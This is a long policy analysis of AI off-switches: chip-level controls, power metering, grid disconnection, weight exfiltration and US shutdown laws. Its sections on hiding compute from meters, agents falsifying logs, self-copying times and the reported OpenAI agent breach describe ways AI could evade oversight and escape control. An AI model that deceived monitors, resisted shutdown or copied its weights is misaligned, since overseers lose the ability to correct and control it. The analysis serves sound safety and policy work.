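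Commercial pressure is part of the problem, because stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and manufacturers compete on speed. Outside testing would help, but the hardware academics Baker and colleagues interviewed said chip companies rarely hire leading laboratories to attack their products.

Correcting a mistake in silicon can mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, security features on AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say the existing features may be good enough.

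Some controls have become harder to defeat. Unlocking an iPhone to run unapproved software was common in the early to mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for several years. However, the designers of the first security blocks would have no earlier attacks to learn from, while Apple had a decade of them.

### Many circuits and sealed cases

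Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weakness. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tries to reverse this by making them defeat thousands of circuits on every chip. Suppose an attacker has to alter 5,000 of 10,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip. The chance that the chip survives is:

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The attacker would ruin about 150 chips for each one unlocked. But if each alteration had a 0.01% risk of ruining the chip, the chip would survive 61% of the time, so the defence depends heavily on how precise the attacker's tools are. Even with precise tools, the attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, including a government, to edit thousands of chips individually.

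Having many blocks doesn't help against a weakness they all share, so the design mixes several kinds on each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack would affect only some of them. It further proposes retiring chips after a planned period, which would limit the time attackers have to study each one but require customers to pay for replacements.

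A government could also tamper with the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari regards this as the most serious threat from governments. Inspectors could take apart and photograph a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered one chip in a hundred, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If someone had altered every chip, inspectors would need to examine only one, but they would still have to recognise a few changed circuits among 80 billion transistors.

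Ansari argues that imperfect protection against tampering is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than obeying for companies and private groups, and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a government cheats, as in nuclear inspections. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, where the fear of being caught may deter a government. It is much less useful in an emergency, because evidence found at a later inspection doesn't stop a model that is already running.

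### Watching the chips from outside

An AI chip with built-in security features has to both do the computing and produce an accurate record of it. Baker and colleagues see advantages in separate devices, which could be designed for security instead of speed and bought from suppliers the inspectors trust. Besides network taps, these devices include *analogue sensors*, which measure physical quantities such as power use.

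Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every data-carrying wire that enters or leaves a data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The taps would record a short mathematical fingerprint of the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. The design uses passive parts to split the light in optical cables, so rival governments would not have to agree on a processor they both trusted. The researchers estimate that building a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the checks happen afterwards, so they would be better at proving that a model had sent something out than at preventing it.

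A power meter can run continuously, and its reading does not pass through software that the data centre's operator controls. Every calculation takes energy, so a meter should show whether chips are doing more work than the operator has declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work a dishonest operator could still hide.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator could do the declared work at the low end of this range and claim it had been at the high end. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on each declared operation would pay for:

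(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations

Uncertainty about how much power the idle chip uses leaves room for a little more. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so the most an operator could hide, as a fraction of that capacity, is the smaller of:

energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

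time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The two are equal, at 1.16, when h is 0.42. So in the worst case, the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in 16-bit operations over the whole period. Real operators might not reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41.

If inspectors can make extra checks, including rerunning the declared work with the chip at a known setting, the most an operator could hide falls sharply, to 5.9%. That is still a lot of computing at a large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform up to about 10²⁰ operations per second. If the same figure applied there, the operator could hide a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in two days. Baker and colleagues accept that outside monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate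 a small amount of undeclared work.

An AI system might be able to hide work from the meter in the same way. Doing so requires control over what the chips calculate and when, which a model would have if it had taken over the cluster's management software. The model could not change the meter, but it could mislead the people reading it. A separate device also only informs people, so somebody still has to be able to stop the chips.

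### Keys, firmware and staff

Few of the proposed hardware controls consist only of hardware. The security blocks accept any licence signed with the correct private key, so a thief who obtained the key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. Keeping backup copies reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

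These measures would limit the damage, but the keys would still be in constant use on computers that an intruder might reach. A signing service would need much better protection than OpenAI's cloud infrastructure had in July 2026, when the company's own agents gained administrator access to part of it.

A flexHEG also depends on firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that its second processor could block the chip from working unless the processor regularly installs an update, for example every three months. These updates would let engineers repair flaws and governments change the rules. But anyone who could get a malicious update signed could also change the rules on every device, however strong its casing.

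Nvidia's protection relies on a long chain of trust. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each chip has a signing key that is permanently installed at the factory and never exposed to software. But to prove to a customer that a machine is safe, the system also needs a remote checking service and evidence from the server's Intel or AMD processor, so the 2025 attack on those processors compromised Nvidia's protection too. The messages that carry the proof can also fail. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a customer could check a genuine server and still end up connected to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

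The mathematics behind the signatures may be the weakest part of these controls. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

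The main security block uses ECDSA, a widely used signature method that predates those standards. It is not known whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms. If it is, someone who understood the weakness might be able to forge licences for every chip that relies on ECDSA. The block could not switch to a new algorithm as a website can, because its method and public key are fixed in the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* had already recommended including some post-quantum blocks alongside those that use no cryptography, and December's announcement makes that look essential.

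An AI system could also try to get around hardware controls by persuading or paying someone with access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors among those who could give an attacker the brief physical access that their attack needs. The AI system would still need that person to keep quiet and do the job properly on every machine it wanted to free, which is much harder than finding a mistake in a program.

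### What is left of the premise

Because a hardware control is by definition one that software on the restrained machine can't change, it is trivially true that a model can't rewrite it from there. The doubtful part is whether a real device fits the definition, and whether a model could get the device or its operators to do what it wants. The likely ways around each control differ between the two opponents:

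| Control | An AI system acting through software and people | An owner with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker thrown by hand | Mislead or recruit the people in charge of it | Leave it on |
| Licence check in firmware | Find a flaw in the firmware, or steal a signing key | The same, or attack the single check physically |
| Security blocks | Steal the licence key or forge licences | The same, or alter thousands of circuits on every chip |
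| FlexHEG | Find a flaw in its firmware, or get a malicious update signed | The same, or open the case without setting off the sensors |

The simplest hardware controls are the hardest for an AI system to defeat. A breaker with no network connection has no firmware to exploit and accepts no signatures, so the system can defeat it only by influencing people. Each feature that makes a control more useful at a distance, such as licences, updates or remote commands, gives the system something else to attack.

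The claim that hardware controls are harder to defeat is mostly unproven when the attacker owns the chip. People with physical access and little money have repeatedly defeated today's protected processors, and the designs that might do better have not been built. Such designs could still make unlocking chips too slow and expensive to do in large numbers, which would help against smugglers.

A company that wants to be able to stop its own model doesn't need to wait for those chips. It has no reason to defeat its own controls, so ordinary breakers and cables that people can disconnect by hand would give it most of what hardware can offer. Del Monte worried about machines that disobey, and stopping those hardly requires a special chip. The main reason to build off-switches into chips is to stop machines whose owners would refuse to use the breaker.

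## Whether the power can be cut in time

Most data centres buy their electricity from a utility, which could disconnect them even if the owner refused to shut off the power. This is the simplest hardware control a government could use, and it needs no new chips. It would stop a runaway AI system only if the people who hold the control could reach every machine the system runs on, which is the third premise in the argument for hardware controls.

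In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that disconnection from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". Part of the difficulty is legal, but even an order that everyone accepted could fail for physical reasons.

### Six steps

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most damaging and least precise.

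| Step | Who acts | Software or hardware | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | Software | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Software, unless someone unplugs a cable | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
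| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Software | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | Hardware, if staff cut the power by hand | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Companies that carry its internet traffic | Either | There are many routes, and missing one is enough; the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
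| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Hardware | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system may have compromised its own monitoring, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. These failures would be very unlikely to coincide in an ordinary accident, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause them deliberately, by deceiving the people in charge and feeding them false records.

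This weakens the case for hardware more than it first appears to, because nobody will order a utility to disconnect a data centre without evidence that something is wrong, and most of that evidence comes from the software in step 1. The sixth step also depends partly on software, because utilities operate many of their breakers remotely. A system that had broken into a utility's control network might be able to block the command, though an engineer at the substation could still open the breaker by hand.

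### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues focus on a moderately capable system running on identifiable hardware, rather than on civilisational emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. They give an imaginary example.

A medium-sized firm licenses a closed model and fine-tunes it to carry out commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies' machines share power and cooling. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines.

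Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders do. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

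The first three steps have failed, but the fourth could still work. Staff at the data centre could switch off the firm's racks, and falsified logs would not keep the machines running. But they would first have to believe the accusation against a paying customer with a verified account and clean records. If they refused and the utility cut off the whole building, every other tenant would lose its grid supply too.

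Investigators would also have to find the building. Colgan and colleagues list failure to find it among five ways an order to cut the power could fail, along with backup power and several legal and institutional uncertainties. A hospital under attack can see the network address the attack comes from, but that address may belong to another victim's computer. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice than those that could have trained it.

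### Backup power

Data centres are designed to survive blackouts. When the grid supply falters, batteries take over immediately while generators, usually diesel, start up. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Northern Virginia has an exceptional concentration of data centres. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, data centres there that had been drawing about 3,000 megawatts moved to backup power, according to *Large Load Risk*, Henry's article for the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, called it the largest such transfer it had experienced. Transfers of about 1,500 megawatts had occurred in July 2024 and February 2025.

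Nobody had ordered these disconnections. According to Power Magazine, most of the lasting loss of demand in the 2024 event came from equipment inside the data centres that counts voltage disturbances. After three disturbances within a minute, it typically switches the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. PJM complains that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too readily. A government hoping to stop a model by cutting the grid supply would face the problem that data centres can keep working without it.

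Data centres can also run without grid power for a long time. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental agency, that a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025. Officials could stop fuel deliveries, but they would still have to wait for the tanks to run dry.

A sudden disconnection can also endanger the grid. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment, so they briefly produce too much when a large customer disconnects. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, warns operators about this risk. In July 2026 the grid's frequency spiked, and the grid operator PJM restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes that the standards allow. A utility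 could cut off several large sites in stages, but this would take longer.

Some sites may have no grid connection to cut. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield, in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, note that a new data centre in the United States or Europe can wait more than five years for a connection, so companies are planning their own power supplies. At a site with its own gas turbines, the government would have to close a pipeline valve instead, and deal with a different company. The move off the grid may not last. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors lack information about how reliable these sites are, and that more problems could push the industry back toward the grid.

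A government would need to cut off grid power only if the operator refused to turn off the machines, since a cooperative operator's staff could do that themselves. But cutting off the grid works badly in that case, because the operator also controls the generators.

### The button by the door

Some data centres have a switch that cuts off backup power as well as the main supply. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, describes an *emergency power-off* system for computer rooms. According to *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, a guide in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, the system has to cut power to the computers and the room's dedicated ventilation, and close the smoke dampers, so that staff can act quickly in a fire. Codebookcity's *National Electrical Code articles and explanations* adds that it must also disconnect the backup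 batteries from the equipment. The control is usually near the door.

Someone in the room could use this button to stop a model in seconds, whether the electricity came from the grid, a battery or a generator. The button is the closest thing in existing law to the hardware off-switch that advocates want.

But the code doesn't require every data centre to have a power-off button. Article 645 offers simpler wiring rules in exchange for the button and other precautions, and EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* explains that a designer can follow the ordinary wiring rules instead. Many would like to, because IT managers dread the buttons as single points of failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*.

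Their fear comes from experience. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes a Michigan healthcare company whose emergency power-off system misfired on Easter Sunday 2003, while it was bringing clinical applications online at a new data centre. The data centre's manager had been through two such outages. Since 2011, the code has let owners who meet stricter conditions leave out the button if the local authority agrees, but they still need another way to cut the power in a fire. The Building Code Forum expects the 2026 edition to keep the intent of the code article but move some of its wording.

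Operators with a working hardware off-switch lobbied for permission to remove it, or designed their buildings to avoid having one, because they worried more about accidental shutdowns than about fires. A law could require such a switch in rooms that house large AI clusters, which would be far cheaper than redesigning the chips. Each switch would cover only its own room, and someone inside the building would have to be willing to press it.

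### Disconnection in Texas

Texas already requires some data centres to accept disconnection to protect its grid. *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, mainly covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. Under the law, before a new customer connects to the high-voltage network, the utility must install any equipment it needs to cut that customer off. The utility would use it when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has to cut demand to prevent a wider collapse.

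Another part of the law lets ERCOT, in an emergency, have a utility order a large site with backup generators either to run them or to reduce its consumption. A data centre can comply by starting its generators, without stopping its computers, so the law is not yet an off-switch for AI. It does require these sites to disclose their generators, so ERCOT should know which sites could keep running after being disconnected.

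In an early test in July 2026, the state's utility commission allowed a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre, a project in partnership with Google, to connect directly to an existing wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the data centre must be able to disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. ERCOT must give an hour's notice when practicable. Crusoe, which first proposed the data centre, objected that 30-minute shutdowns damage servers and can destroy data. The commission replied that Crusoe had accepted this commercial risk in return for a faster connection.

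That reply is a useful precedent for anyone who wants a compulsory off-switch, but the industry is likely to respond by securing its own backup power. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that such an arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity", Utility Dive reports. The wider site will also have 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines. A rule that lets the utility disconnect a data centre gives the owner a reason to stop depending on the utility, unless the rule also requires the computers to stop.

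### Copies on other machines

A government could solve all of these problems and still fail, because switching off one data centre does not affect a copy of the model in another. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, and it applies equally to breakers, buttons and off-switches built into the chips of only some machines.

Vox notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centres, and Axios concludes that there is no single plug to pull. This only makes a shutdown more laborious, as long as the developer knows where all the copies are. A copy that nobody has a record of is a greater danger.

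Such a copy would be hard to find from its electricity use. Amazon's Ergo model fits on four servers with eight H100s each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, this setup draws 48 kilowatts, about as much as 40 average American homes. The 75-megawatt threshold in Texas is more than 1,500 times higher.

How long a model would need to copy itself depends on the size of its weights and the speed of its connection:

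copying time = size of the weights file ÷ rate at which data can leave the site

Ergo's weights take up 2.2 terabytes. Copying them off the site over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second would take about 29 minutes, just under the half-hour that Texas allows for disconnection. An extra hour's notice would allow time for three copies in total.

This is close to the worst case, because the model would need access to its own weights, a fast, unmonitored connection, and suitable machines ready at the other end. Operators can also make copying much slower. If a physical device limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, sending the weights would take 25 days. The same connection could still carry the ordinary text output of about 2,500 copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut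 the transfer to about six days, which is still long enough for people to respond. For a model that does not serve millions of customers, a limit like this may be more useful than a faster way of cutting the power.

Evaluators in 2025 generally found that leading models could manage many of the steps in copying themselves but could not reliably complete the whole process. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page accompanying the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers have repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights. It criticizes the companies for dismissing each incident on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. Those were reasonable explanations for early results, but incompetence becomes a weaker explanation with every new model. By October 2026, Colgan and colleagues thought some agents could move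 rapidly to almost any device.

They therefore limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power helps only if people can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the system moves. Detection may take the longest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the company noticed suspicious activity, so a faster switch would have saved very little time.

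But breaking into a computer is much easier than running a large model on it. An agent that controls machines in a hundred companies may still depend on one cluster to run its model. Cutting the power there would stop the agent, apart from any simple programs it had left behind. The case for a power cut is even stronger during training, which uses tens of thousands of chips at sites that can't easily be moved. Stopping a training run doesn't delete weights already saved, but it prevents the run from improving them.

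### Last resorts

If copies had spread widely, governments might consider attacking the infrastructure the copies run on. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the policy institute RAND, examined some of these extreme options in November 2025 and found that each had serious limitations and risks.

One option is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics over a large area. Vermeer considers the pulse's effect on AI highly uncertain because equipment varies in how well it is shielded. The detonation would also damage critical infrastructure and could lead to nuclear war, so he considers it highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

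Another option is to shut down the internet by manipulating the system that routes its traffic, disrupting the system that translates names into addresses, or physically disconnecting key equipment. Vermeer found major technical and logistical barriers to this. Even if it worked, copies of the AI would keep running on the machines they already occupied, but they could no longer coordinate or reach new victims over the network.

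Officials might also struggle to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that mistook the agents for a foreign power's hackers might retaliate against that country while the machines kept running.

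Because these options are so poor, preventing the first copy from escaping matters more than planning how to destroy copies that have already spread. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, recommends that governments better protect model weights and the techniques used to make them. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that faster ways to shut down data centres may be only "a minor palliative" if an AI system's abilities grow too suddenly for people to notice. That is probably right about a system that has already escaped, but too pessimistic about one still confined to known machines.

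### The cost of a successful shutdown

A successful shutdown may harm people who had nothing to do with the runaway system. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. A hospital may use a model to schedule operations or transcribe patients' notes, and a grid operator may use one to forecast demand. If the government disconnects the data centre where their models run, they lose them without warning.

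Cutting the power could also disable the tools of the people fighting the runaway system. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI to analyse the July intrusion. In the example of the agent on rented machines, a hospital's security team might be using a model hosted in the same building as the agent, and a power cut would disable both.

These costs affect how certain officials need to be before they act. Let C be the harm a shutdown causes, D the damage the system will do if nobody stops it, s the chance that the shutdown works, and p the probability that the alarm is genuine. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if:

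p > C ÷ (s × D)

Suppose the damage a shutdown is meant to prevent would be ten times the harm of the shutdown itself. If the shutdown has a 90% chance of working, officials should act once they think the alarm is at least 11% likely to be genuine. If copies elsewhere reduce that chance to 30%, they should wait until the alarm is at least 33% likely to be genuine. But waiting for more evidence gives the system time to copy itself, which further lowers the chance that a shutdown will work.

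More selective controls would reduce the harm. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Nvidia launched Sentry in September 2026, a hardware-level product designed to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses to list their agents and divide them into small groups, each with its own identity and permissions, so they can cut off one group and keep the others.

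Organisations can also prepare to work without AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Such preparation could matter as much as the design of the off-switch. If hospitals and utilities can manage for a few days without a particular model, officials can justify shutting it down earlier and on weaker evidence, when there may still be only one copy.

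## Who may order a shutdown, and what limits that power

Somebody must have the authority to use an AI off-switch, and the fourth premise in the argument for hardware controls is that this person will make the right decision in time. If a company won't stop its own model, a government may have to order the shutdown, and its officials could be slow, misinformed or politically motivated.

Congress has not passed a law specifically for ordering AI shutdowns, but the US government has already used powers meant for controlling exports to force two leading models offline.

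### The June 2026 order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it, on national security grounds, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

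Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. The dispute was about a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

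The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Lawyers think the letter relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

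Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, but these never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks the model a question. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. Rozenshtein also suggests that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers.

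Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the letter as "standardless". No published rule set out how serious a flaw had to be, what evidence the government needed, or what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the ban was lifted after several weeks and had hurt people who defend networks against cyberattacks.

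The case is good evidence that a government can get a model taken offline quickly, without special chips, if the company obeys. But the order restricted customers and staff rather than the models, and its terms would have let Anthropic's American employees keep running both. If either model had been acting on its own inside the company's data centres, the order would not have stopped it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

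The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill on runaway AI systems, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company operating it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2 for an hour of H100 time, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If Amazon trained its Ergo model on 20 trillion tokens, the computing would have cost about $9 million, so the act would not apply. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models could also fall below the $100 million threshold, since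 most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They would be more likely to exceed it if regulators also counted the experiments and failed runs behind a system, which the bill's wording may allow. The department would update the definitions every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The act lets the company choose how to do these things, so it does not require hardware controls. Software could do all of them, but a circuit breaker could not suspend a single account. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving users to an earlier version. The act does not list pausing a training run, though "shut down" might include it.

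The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which means that, outside structured testing, one of these things has happened:

- The system has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its conduct, which the developer or operator did not intend, has killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It has hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
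- It has pursued a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Officials could act before any deaths or damage if a system had resisted shutdown or hidden something. This is sensible, but the definitions are very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the response be proportionate to the incident. The power also applies only after an incident has occurred. If a model was helping a terrorist and showed no sign of resisting its developer, the department might have to wait until ten people had died.

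Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had acted. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The act sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

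Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The higher figure is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies, but it is a much weaker deterrent for Anthropic, which spends roughly $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure. A company could avoid a violation for a technical defect by fixing it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to test their off-switches, but it could also leave a powerful model running for a month without a working one.

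The sponsors also cited the June export order when they announced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. But a jailbreak that a tester finds is hard to fit into any of the four categories, so the act would probably not have authorised that order. The act also wouldn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so an administration that couldn't meet the act's conditions could still issue another export order by letter.

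### The Hugging Face breach

The sponsors' main example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services on the way. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. These dates contradict the view of some critics, reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to this one incident.

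The early date may explain why the definitions fit the breach so badly. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and the act exempts anything done in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, since the act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" doesn't require a controlled environment. The act also applies to companies that offer the technology to others, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident.

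Even with better definitions, the department would not have known whom to order, because OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only after the breach was over. The act would then have given the company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it.

Congress could fix the exemption by ending it as soon as a model reaches any system outside the test. It has little time to do so this year, because the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants a vote before then. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that off-switch requirements could attract the supermajorities in Congress needed to override a presidential veto.

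### California's plan

California could act sooner. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including a frontier-model "kill switch" that an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

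The agencies' November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A shutdown order would take effect immediately and remain in force pending court review, but a developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures needed to remove the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

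These limits are better than those in the federal bill, which does not say when an order must end. California's plan also lets officials act on an imminent threat instead of waiting for an incident. The developer would be responsible first for containing its model, and the state would step in if the developer refused or could not act.

Large developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says they would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and public access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Hardware might be the easiest way for a developer to pass such a test, although the published accounts mention no requirement to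 use it.

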